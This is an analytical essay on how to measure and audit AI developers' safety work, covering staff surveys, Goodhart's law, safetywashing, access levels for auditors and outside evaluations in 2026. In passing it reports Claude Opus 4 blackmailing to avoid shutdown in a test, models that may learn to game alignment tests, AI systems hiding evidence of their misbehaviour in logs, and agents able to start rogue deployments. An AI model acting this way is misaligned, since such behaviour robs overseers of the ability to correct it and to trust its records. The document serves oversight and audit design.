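| Worse | Better | Employees have stopped reporting incidents | Complaints from customers and other outsiders |
| Worse | Better | Managers are cutting corners that haven't caused harm yet | Release calendars and the time spent on each test |

Suppose the records show staff completing every required safety test, but 30% of the testers say they skipped one in the past three months. An investigator could pick 20 tests at random and compare how long each took with how long it should take. If two-hour tests regularly finished in four minutes, the testers were telling the truth and the completion figure is unreliable. If the times look normal, the testers may have been thinking of optional tests, and the next survey needs a clearer question.

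### What safety surveys predict in other industries

Factories and building sites have used staff surveys to study accidents for decades. Researchers there measure "safety climate", roughly employees' shared impression of how much priority their managers give to safety. In *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (2000), Zohar surveyed 53 work groups at a metal-processing plant and then counted minor injuries for five months. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer injuries, even after he allowed for differences in how risky their work was.

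Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) pooled earlier studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* and found that injuries predicted a company's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt give their employer a worse score. A low score may therefore reflect a past accident rather than predict a future one, so researchers testing a survey's predictions have to count only the accidents that come after it. Of the topics surveyed, employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. The link weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which is a reason to repeat a survey often.

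The accident records can mislead as well. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared medical records with the injuries that 38 construction contractors reported. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have reported, and those with a good climate left out 47%. If one contractor of each kind had 100 such injuries, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the other 53, so the worse employer would look nearly three times as safe.

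AI developers could learn from this, but a survey that predicts small incidents may be little help in predicting a catastrophe.

### Designing a staff survey

An outside organisation should run the survey and hold the raw answers. Employees have reason to hold back if their manager might read their answers, and those who own shares in the company may want it to look safe no matter who reads them. The outside organisation can give each person a code and keep the list that links codes to names. It can then survey the same people again the next year, or ask someone for more detail, without telling the company who they are. It should not publish separate results for small teams, such as those with fewer than ten respondents.

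The survey also needs a full sampling frame, a list of everyone whose views it is meant to represent. The list should include contractors and people who left during the past year, since they may know most about what went wrong. If the company picks the participants, it can leave out its critics without changing any answers. METR also wants companies to describe what access the participants had to the model and for how long.

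Most questions should ask about specific events instead of general impressions. "Does the company take safety seriously?" invites loyalty, and nobody can check the answer. These questions are more useful:

A staff survey could ask, "In the past three months, did anyone ask you to skip, shorten or postpone a safety test? How many times?" It could also ask, "Did you have a safety concern that you did not raise? What stopped you?" and "Did you see an AI system do something it was not authorised to do? Did anyone record it?"

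An outside investigator can check many of the answers against the records. A single credible report of a skipped test is worth following up even if it barely changes the percentages. An investigator who contacts people about their answers should also contact a random selection of those who reported no problems. The investigator should publish the original answers next to any corrected ones, with a separate count of blank answers.

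When a survey question asks for a number, the published results need to include more than an average. *wunan's shortform* quotes a summary of an Anthropic system card in which the median gain among heavy users was 2x but the mean was above 3x. A few very high answers probably pulled up the mean, and a chart of all the answers would show whether they did.

The response rate matters at least as much. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 answer, and 15 of those (5%) say that somebody pressed them to skip a test. If none of the other 700 would have said so, the figure for the whole company is 1.5%. If all of them would have, it is 71.5%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey doesn't rule out either. If 900 people answer and 5% report pressure, the range shrinks to between 4.5% and 14.5%. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if the company publishes the 5% without the response rate.

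Finally, the wording should stay the same from one survey to the next. METR's value questions were meant to measure roughly the same thing, yet their medians ranged from 1.4 to 2, so a company could appear to improve by more than 40% just by switching questions. If a question has to change, the outsider can give the old version to a random half of the staff and the new version to the other half. The difference between the two halves' answers estimates the effect of the new wording alone.

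## How countable outputs can displace the safety goal

A well-worded survey or carefully defined indicator can stop working once someone stands to gain from the result. Suppose an AI developer starts paying its safety engineers a bonus for every severe flaw they fix within 30 days. They will probably fix more flaws on time. But an engineer who notices a model behaving oddly, in a way nobody has yet classed as a flaw, now loses money if she spends a week finding out why.

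This is goal displacement, in which an organisation pursues whatever earns it a good score instead of its real goal. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term in 1940 for officials who come to treat following the rules as an end in itself. In the example, quick repairs have replaced the goal of a safer model.

### Fraud, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goal displacement doesn't require anyone to lie. In the example, every repair is real and the published number is correct. If the engineers had recorded repairs they never made, that would be fraud, and an auditor could expose it by testing the repairs.

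Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated about British monetary policy, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). For example, the developer may have seen less misuse of its models in months with many quick repairs. If its engineers now earn their bonuses by blocking only the exact wording that triggered each flaw, the number of repairs no longer predicts misuse.

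Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the children spent lessons memorising answers.

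These problems often occur together, but goal displacement can also occur alone. The engineers might repair every flaw properly, and quick repairs might still be associated with less misuse of the known kinds, even though nobody is looking for unknown kinds. An auditor who checked only the figures would find nothing wrong.

### Work that managers can see and results that they can't

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's daily work, which he called outputs, and whether they can observe what the work achieves, which he called outcomes. His outputs include work that leaves nothing to count, such as a police officer calming an argument. The last column applies his scheme to AI safety:

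| Type | Work visible? | Result visible? | Government example | Similar safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Collecting taxes | Repairing a known flaw and retesting it |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Testing a model for dangerous abilities |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Hunting for flaws alone, for a reward per proven flaw |
| Coping | No | No | Police on patrol | Deciding whether odd behaviour is worth investigating |

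For a developer's own managers, most work against catastrophes is procedural, because they can see whether their staff ran the tests but not whether the tests prevented anything. For outsiders it is closer to coping, because without the developer's consent they can't see much of the work either.

Wilson observed that in procedural agencies, how people do their jobs comes to matter more than whether their work achieves anything. A peacetime army, for example, can inspect uniforms every morning, but it can't learn whether the inspections help it fight until there is a war.

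### The argument for displacement

The case for expecting the same in AI safety goes like this:

1. It is hard to observe how much harm safety work prevents.
2. It is easy to count some of the outputs, such as tests and reports.
3. Developers or their staff gain when the counts go up.
4. Safety staff have limited time and computing power.
5. So they will take time and computing power away from work that nobody counts.

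A prevented catastrophe is hard to observe, but some everyday harms are not. Anyone can pose as a child, ask a chatbot a few hundred questions, and record how often it gives an answer it shouldn't. If a developer neglected child safety to run more tests of something else, outsiders would have a decent chance of noticing.

Tests and reports are easy to count, but a developer can also easily raise the count. If it rewords one question 2,000 times, it can report 2,000 tests.

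The most doubtful claim is that developers gain from higher counts. No scorecard of AI companies carries a penalty, and disclosure indices mostly affect a company's reputation. But the pressure is growing, because some promises now carry legal duties or deadlines. A company can meet the White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor by hiring anyone who qualifies, even if the auditor then examines very little. Managers may also tie bonuses or promotions to counts, and outsiders would rarely hear about it.

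A developer's effort is more limited over short periods. In the month before a launch, it has a fixed number of testers, so required tests take time away from their other work. Over two years, it can hire more people, so a reward for testing could add effort instead of just moving it.

The argument also assumes that counted and uncounted work compete. An engineer who reads 500 transcripts to count known kinds of incident may notice a new kind. If the two help each other like this, rewarding the count could produce more of both.

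### A model with two tasks

Economists' standard way of working out when a reward will backfire comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which sought to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward part of the job. Home renovation contracts, for example, seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and a date is easy to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a builder in a hurry would neglect things the homeowner can't easily measure, such as attention to detail.

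In a simple version of their model, a safety engineer puts c units of effort into work that her employer counts, such as running standard tests, and u units into work that it doesn't count, such as investigating strange results. Her total effort is T = c + u.

cost to the engineer = (T − 10)² / 2

value to the company = c × u

The cost is zero when T is 10, because most people are willing to do some work for a salary without further encouragement. The value is a product because, in this example, tests are useless if nobody investigates the results, and there is nothing to investigate without tests.

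On a fixed salary, the engineer chooses T = 10. She doesn't mind how she divides it, so she does what her manager asks. If her manager asks for 4 units of counted work and 6 of uncounted work, the result is worth 4 × 6 = 24.

Now the company offers her a bonus of 2 for each unit of counted work. Moving a unit from uncounted to counted work earns her 2 and takes no extra effort, so she moves all of it. She also works more, until the burden of an extra unit, T − 10, equals the bonus at T = 12. The value of her work is now 12 × 0 = 0, and the company pays her 24 in bonuses. A bonus of only 0.01 would also have reduced the value to zero, because she doesn't otherwise care how she divides her time.

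A collapse this complete depends on several assumptions:

- The engineer finds both kinds of work equally tiring. If she enjoyed investigating strange results, a bonus of 0.01 would not stop her.
- The uncounted work is essential. If the value were c + u instead of c × u, the bonus would raise it from 10 to 12.
- She does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If she did none, a fixed salary would also produce nothing.
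- Her employer has no way to reward the uncounted work.
- She doesn't care whether the models are safe.

The last assumption is unfair to most safety engineers. Suppose instead that each unit of value to the company is worth 0.2 to the engineer, because she wants the models to be safe. (This is an addition to Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.) On a fixed salary, she would put about 5.6 units into each kind of work, for a value of 31. With the bonus of 2, she would put 11.1 units into counted work and 1.1 into uncounted work, for a value of 12. Her concern for safety keeps the value above zero, but the bonus still cuts it by more than half.

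Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the worker doesn't mind which task she does, the best contract of the kind they consider has no bonus. They also show that when work on either task helps with the other, an employer should reward the measured one more strongly. It is therefore worth finding out whether a safety team's tasks compete or help each other before attaching a reward to them.

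### Waiting times in English health care

From 2001, the government gave each hospital or ambulance trust (the local organisation that runs the service) in England's National Health Service an annual star rating. The ratings were based on about 50 kinds of target, and a few "key targets" mattered most. The government published the ratings, and managers of trusts that did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror".

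Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using these departments. The National Audit Office also found that patients were more satisfied. Since 1996, the target for ambulance trusts had been to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some had been reaching only 40%. This became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust was reaching nearly 70%.

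The best evidence that the ratings made a difference comes from the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. In March 2003, according to the official figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The share of the waiting list that had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and these shares had not generally improved. LSE, the university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times.

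But some of the reported improvement was not real. The inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Records from such trusts showed a suspicious cluster of journeys that took just under eight minutes and hardly any that took slightly more. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Errors in patients' memories seem unlikely to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

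Other trusts reported true figures but harmed patients to achieve them. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could see them within four hours of entry, because the four-hour target was measured from when patients came in. That left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

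The eye clinic is the clearest case of goal displacement, because an auditor who checked new patients' waiting times would have found that the hospital met its target. One study also found no relationship between a hospital's overall star rating and how well it treated adults in critical care.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of trusts had gamed a target. They also worried that gaming would spread as honest managers saw that honesty put them at a disadvantage. AI developers could face the same temptation, since scorecards rank them against their competitors.

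### What AI developers can count

The number of tests is probably the easiest safety output to inflate, because rewording old questions takes less work than inventing new ones. A developer under pressure to test more would tend to repeat what it already knows how to test.

The number of pages or reports published is hardly a better measure. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would have counted as one report whether it described the company's research speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2" or "roughly two". Long reports also take time, and the people best suited to write them are often those who would otherwise be investigating the models.

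A developer can increase its bounty payments by rewarding people for minor bugs while excluding the problems it would rather not hear about. In 2024, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Bounties for severe flaws are a better measure, especially if someone outside the company decides which flaws qualify, but the total paid would still fall if the models got safer.

Thresholds can also discourage improvement beyond them. English ambulance trusts aimed for the 75% target and generally not much higher. A developer that may release a model if up to 1% of its answers are prohibited has little reason to reduce that figure to 0.1%. If it expects this year's result to become next year's target, it also has a reason not to beat this year's target by much. Soviet factory managers understood this, and Bevan and Hood quote the advice that a wise director fulfils the plan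 by 105% but never by 125%.

### Safetywashing

Benchmark scores are harder to inflate than page counts and measure something about the model itself. But a model can score better on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

Researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (including tests of mathematics and general knowledge) into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

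MT-Bench, which measures how well a model answers a series of questions in conversation, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Each benchmark's correlation with the amount of computation used in training was almost the same. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So MT-Bench, which developers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, was at least as closely related to general capability as a typical capability benchmark.

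These figures are rough because they come from only 26 models. Allowing only for chance, the true correlation for Chatbot Arena could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. People can also be expected to prefer answers from a more capable model, and both benchmarks mainly measure helpfulness. Ren and colleagues reported high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, but not all, and had difficulty predicting which ones would have them.

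A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be relevant to safety. More capable models may cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, though they could also do more damage in the wrong hands. The correlation matters mostly for judging how much of a gain came from safety work. Suppose a developer's new model scores 86 on a safety benchmark, up from 70 for the old one, and other models as capable as the new one typically score 85. The developer can truthfully announce a gain of 16 points, but its safety work seems to account for only about 1 of them. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability, which would let readers make this comparison.

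A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, because a benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

### Doubts about newer safety tests

The models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, and many researchers have turned to scheming evaluations, which test whether a model secretly acts against its users' wishes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. Without a control condition, such as the same task without the feature meant to provoke scheming, a researcher can't tell whether the model was scheming or just following its instructions.

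In the best-known test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a man's affair if he shut it down. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that the researchers kept removing the model's other options until blackmail was the best one left. Lynch defends this as a way to show people what the risks look like, and points out that the model could still have accepted being replaced. That seems a reasonable defence of a demonstration, but the test doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use. A fall in the blackmail rate from one model to the next may therefore have little to do with safety.

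Other researchers thought the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that it lumped his work with weaker studies, although the institute had credited his paper with a strong control condition. The institute also said that its criticisms did not apply to every paper. But the problems extend beyond research on scheming. A review of 445 AI evaluations on a range of subjects found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring and claimed more than their evidence supported.

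A newer concern is that developers may train their models to pass alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. In that case, the model would resemble the pupils in Texarkana. It would not need to have seen the actual questions, because it could learn how to behave in situations that look like tests.

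To find out whether a benchmark tracks safety, a researcher would have to compare models' scores with how often the models cause harm in actual use. Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with capability scores, which addresses a different question. Outsiders would need developers' help to make the more useful comparison with harm.

### Is imperfect counting better than none?

A developer or regulator might accept these problems and still argue that a flawed count is better than none, and English waiting times support that argument. Long waits had been a problem for 40 years before the targets, and many patients clearly benefited from shorter waits. Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish targets, because the alternatives had failed too.

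Scheming tests have a similar defence, since a developer that ran none would have no warning. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford who worked on the review of 445 evaluations, thinks flawed tests can still show where to look more closely.

The reply is a much stronger case for counting than for rewarding people for the count. In the model with two tasks, the company could have recorded the engineer's tests without doing any harm if it had not tied a bonus to them. An evaluator can likewise collect 50 figures about a developer and use them to decide what to investigate, without attaching consequences to any of them. Bevan and Hood cite the view that most indicators are tin openers rather than dials, meaning that they are more useful for raising questions than for giving measurements.

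Outsiders should also be slower to reward counts when the uncounted work guards against a catastrophe. If a clinic neglects follow-up appointments, someone will eventually notice patients going blind, but the first visible result of a developer's failure to investigate signs that its model is deceiving people could be much worse, and by then it could be too late to correct.

### Making a count harder to game

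One remedy is to keep developers from knowing which work will count. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. An evaluator could publish 20 indicators with their definitions, then pick five at random at the end of each quarter and score only those. The developer would know the rules in advance, so it couldn't fairly complain that the definitions had changed afterwards.

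The model shows why this could work. Suppose the company can measure either kind of work but not both. After the engineer has finished, it tosses a coin and pays her 4 per unit for whichever kind comes up. If she does 12 units of one kind, she gets either 48 or nothing. If she does 6 of each, she gets 24 for certain. The average payment is 24 either way, so an engineer who dislikes risk will do 6 of each, and her work will be worth 6 × 6 = 36. The earlier bonus, which destroyed the value of her work, also cost 24. The coin toss works only if somebody can measure the second kind of work, so it won't help if that work leaves no trace.

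Rotation means replacing some of the indicators or test questions each year, before developers have much time to adapt to them, but nobody can then compare a new test's result with last year's. An evaluator could keep a third of the questions secret and unchanged to track changes over time, though these questions would gradually leak or become too easy.

Qualitative judgement can assess work that no indicator covers. Bevan and Hood recommend random visits to hospitals. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from a member of staff. They also think a visit might have revealed the high death rate among children at a heart surgery unit in Bristol, where staff were distressed about what was happening. Cotra wants evaluators of AI companies to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk and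 looking for evidence, because the companies' claims are mostly too imprecise to verify. A developer can't easily prepare for an investigation when it doesn't know the question in advance. But two investigators may reach different conclusions from the same visit, and they may report more favourably on a company that charms them.

Where a count is easy to game, the reward for it should be weak. For the engineer who cares about safety, the size of the bonus makes all the difference:

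| Bonus per counted unit | Counted work | Uncounted work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 31 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 12 |

A small bonus here does almost no good but also no harm, so a company that needs some reward for testing, perhaps because the tests are dull, could offer one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another solution, which is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could give one team targets and bonuses for running the required tests, and pay another team a fixed salary to look for problems that the tests don't cover. Nobody on the second team would lose money by spending a week on a strange result. But the company as a whole may still gain from a high test count, and it decides how many people work on each team. An outsider should ask for both headcounts every year, and find out why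 if the first team grows while the second shrinks.

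## What an auditor needs to see

A developer that reports 20 people looking for unexpected problems may be counting 15 who spend their days running required tests. To find out, an outsider needs non-public information, such as the team's work records or answers from the people themselves. In an audit, an outside party uses such information to check a developer's claims, and what the audit can establish depends on which information the auditor sees.

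METR has said that its own early work fell short of this. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements and lacked the necessary access, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release.

### Five kinds of access

Suppose that a developer makes this claim about a new model:

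> We ran 5,000 tests of whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. It gave prohibited help in 20 of them (0.4%). Our safety team reviewed the results and approved the release.

An auditor with access to the model can run similar tests and check whether they get a rate near 0.4%. But the auditor can't learn from the model how many tests the developer ran or who approved the release, and can learn little about how the company uses its models internally. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

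An auditor can read the safety framework, the test plan and the release approval to judge whether the framework required the planned tests and whether the approval follows from the results. To check the figures in these documents, she also needs the records behind them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, which the report only summarised.

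The auditor can use the raw records, in this case the 5,000 transcripts, to count the prohibited answers again and check whether the graders applied their own rules. But she can't use them to find tests that nobody recorded or to learn why someone stopped a series of tests early.

Staff can often explain such things. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, using internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Interviews are a poor way to check the 0.4%, though, because people remember events better than quantities.

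The claim that the safety team approved the release is the hardest to check afterwards, because a signature doesn't show that the team was free to refuse. An auditor who follows the discussion as it happens can see whether anyone objected, how the managers replied, and whether they had already booked the launch event. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks to detect risks before they affect the public. But watching a decision doesn't show that it was correct, and managers who know that an auditor will attend a meeting can make the decision beforehand.

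### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors spend more time, have more access, and rely less on the company's honesty.

AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. It is an audit over a limited period, and its conclusions are mainly about one system. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company, so they have to assume that the company is broadly honest.

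At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. They depend less on the company's statements, but a determined company could still deceive them.

AAL-3 would remove more of these assumptions. Under AAL-4, auditing would be continuous, and auditors would no longer need to assume the company was honest. Neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

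To check the claim about biological weapons, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat some of the tests and read the developer's report on them. An AAL-2 auditor might also inspect the transcripts, interview the safety team and ask how often it has blocked a release.

An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds.

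### Access levels under the EU code

Another scheme from January 2026 has confusingly similar labels but covers only tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access. The code says this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but not what any of these involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose an access level (AL) for each:

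| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some of the model's internal values | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internal values and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

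Deeper access can reveal behavior that an evaluator would miss by only asking the model questions. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, she may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can then calculate the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear. With white-box access, she can retrain a copy of the model to stop refusing, which helps show whether it lacks a dangerous ability or just refuses to use it.

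Information about the model helps too. An evaluator who knows which safeguards the developer installed can try to get around those specifically, and one who has seen the internal test results can look for what the developer didn't test.

The taxonomy treats time separately. Some evaluators get no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hurried evaluator may mistake a fault in her own test for a weakness in the model, and report that the model can't do something it can.

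Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the standards may change. The lowest one is unfortunately named "best practice", so a developer that gave evaluators little more than a chat window could say that it followed best practice. AL3 is also not a substitute for a high assurance level, because an evaluator could have every number inside a model and still not know who in the company uses it or whether anyone monitors those users.

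### Wrong records and missing records

Reading all 5,000 transcripts in the example would take a long time, but a random sample is usually enough to detect widespread errors. Suppose that 100 of the transcripts (2%) are wrong because a grader marked a prohibited answer as harmless. The chance that a random sample of 150 contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

If the auditor finds no errors in the 150, she can be 95% confident that at most about 2% of the transcripts are wrong.

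Now suppose that all 5,000 transcripts are correct, but the developer ran 5,100 tests and left off the list 100 in which the model gave prohibited help. The true rate is 120 out of 5,100, or about 2.4%, which is about six times the published figure. The auditor can't draw a missing transcript. Even if she read everything on the list, she would count 20 prohibited answers and confirm the developer's claim.

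Financial auditors call this the completeness problem and test for it separately. To check that a company's recorded sales are real, an auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the matching deliveries. This test can't find sales missing from the ledger, so she also picks deliveries and looks for their entries.

Some safety claims depend almost entirely on whether the logs are complete. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research agreed to assess in November 2026. One is that the models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A million harmless transcripts can't establish this if one weekend's log is missing. Logs can go missing by accident, for example when somebody forgets to connect a new tool to the monitor.

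### How to look for what is missing

The auditor should draw the random sample of 150 transcripts herself, after the developer has handed over the full list of 5,000. Otherwise the developer could choose its best 150, or learn the selection early and tidy those entries first. She should also read all 20 transcripts that the developer marked as prohibited, because the sample has only a 3% chance of including any particular transcript and would probably miss a single terrible one.

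To find a missing test, the auditor has to reconcile the developer's records with a second record that somebody else made for another purpose. For example, she could compare the computing bills with the experiment logs. If a cloud provider charged the developer for 10 million chip-hours and the logs account for 9.2 million, someone has to explain the other 800,000. Crashed jobs and idle machines might explain them, but so might a training run that nobody logged.

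The method works only for experiments large enough to make a visible difference to the bill. If the 100 missing tests used 50 chip-hours, they would account for only 0.0005% of it, too little to notice. The auditor would do better with a record that has one entry per test. If the company paid outside biologists to grade the answers, their invoices would cover 5,100 answers when the list contains only 5,000. If runs are numbered automatically, gaps in the numbers would also reveal the missing tests.

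The auditor could also check the list against staff messages, by picking 150 tests that engineers mentioned to each other and looking for each one. Since about 2% of all the tests are missing from the list, she would have a roughly 95% chance of finding at least one gap, provided that engineers were as likely to mention the missing tests as the others. They might mention the missing tests less often if they knew that someone wanted to hide those tests. The auditor would also need access to the messages. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors OpenAI announced in November has access to its internal Slack.

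A developer can remove or alter records once it knows that an audit is coming, so it should commit to the contents of its logs beforehand. One way is to send the auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's log that evening. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone edits a single character of the log, and it reveals nothing about the log's contents. Months later, the auditor can recalculate the hash from the log and check whether the two match. A match proves that the log hasn't changed since that day, but not that it was complete. AI systems may tamper with logs too. METR warned in October 2026 that they were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and it wants developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

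The simplest way to learn about 100 missing tests may be to ask the people who ran them, without their managers present. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under the stricter terms of Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to mention the missing tests in confidence would probably say nothing. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. That may work for ordinary questions, but asking for a statement about 100 missing tests would reveal to OpenAI that someone had told the assessor about them.

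### What outsiders saw in 2026

Developers chose how much to show in all of the main arrangements of 2026, and the terms varied widely:

| Arrangement | Evaluators | Period | What they could see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company exercise | METR | February 16 to March 16 | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about AI use and monitoring | The companies supplied the information |
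| OpenAI pilot | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | July 21 to August 11 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | An escort on site, and devices that never left the building |
| Anthropic's top tier | Six METR staff | From October | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
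| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people | Four months, under an agreement announced in November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff only, and OpenAI may withhold information |

The four-company exercise was the broadest. METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, not just a model about to be released. It investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

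METR had access to the models, so it could run its own tests of the means. The opportunity depended on each company's safeguards, and there METR relied more on what the companies told it, though a researcher's separate hands-on test of Anthropic's monitoring also helped. METR says the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it gave the companies considerable control over what became public. The exercise still went well beyond testing one finished model, and METR tentatively plans to repeat it in late 2026.

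The OpenAI pilot was much narrower but went deeper. The two researchers had access to the code of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they spent three weeks attacking it. A document review would probably have missed the flaws they found, since a company's description of a monitor normally covers only what its engineers believe it does. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, but the evaluators had not verified this. Such findings can also go out of date quickly. According to Reuters, the researchers assessed the system as it stood on July 21 or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

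Anthropic announced three tiers of independent evaluators on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. The middle tier receives more information. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and so far only METR has it. Anthropic's staff can share information with six people at METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in the closed categories. The tiers also differ in what evaluators may publish.

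In theory, METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the four for testing completeness, because the team can follow up a stray remark without asking for a new agreement. It looks closest to AAL-2. How well it works in practice will depend on how freely Anthropic's staff talk and whether the team has time to investigate what they say.

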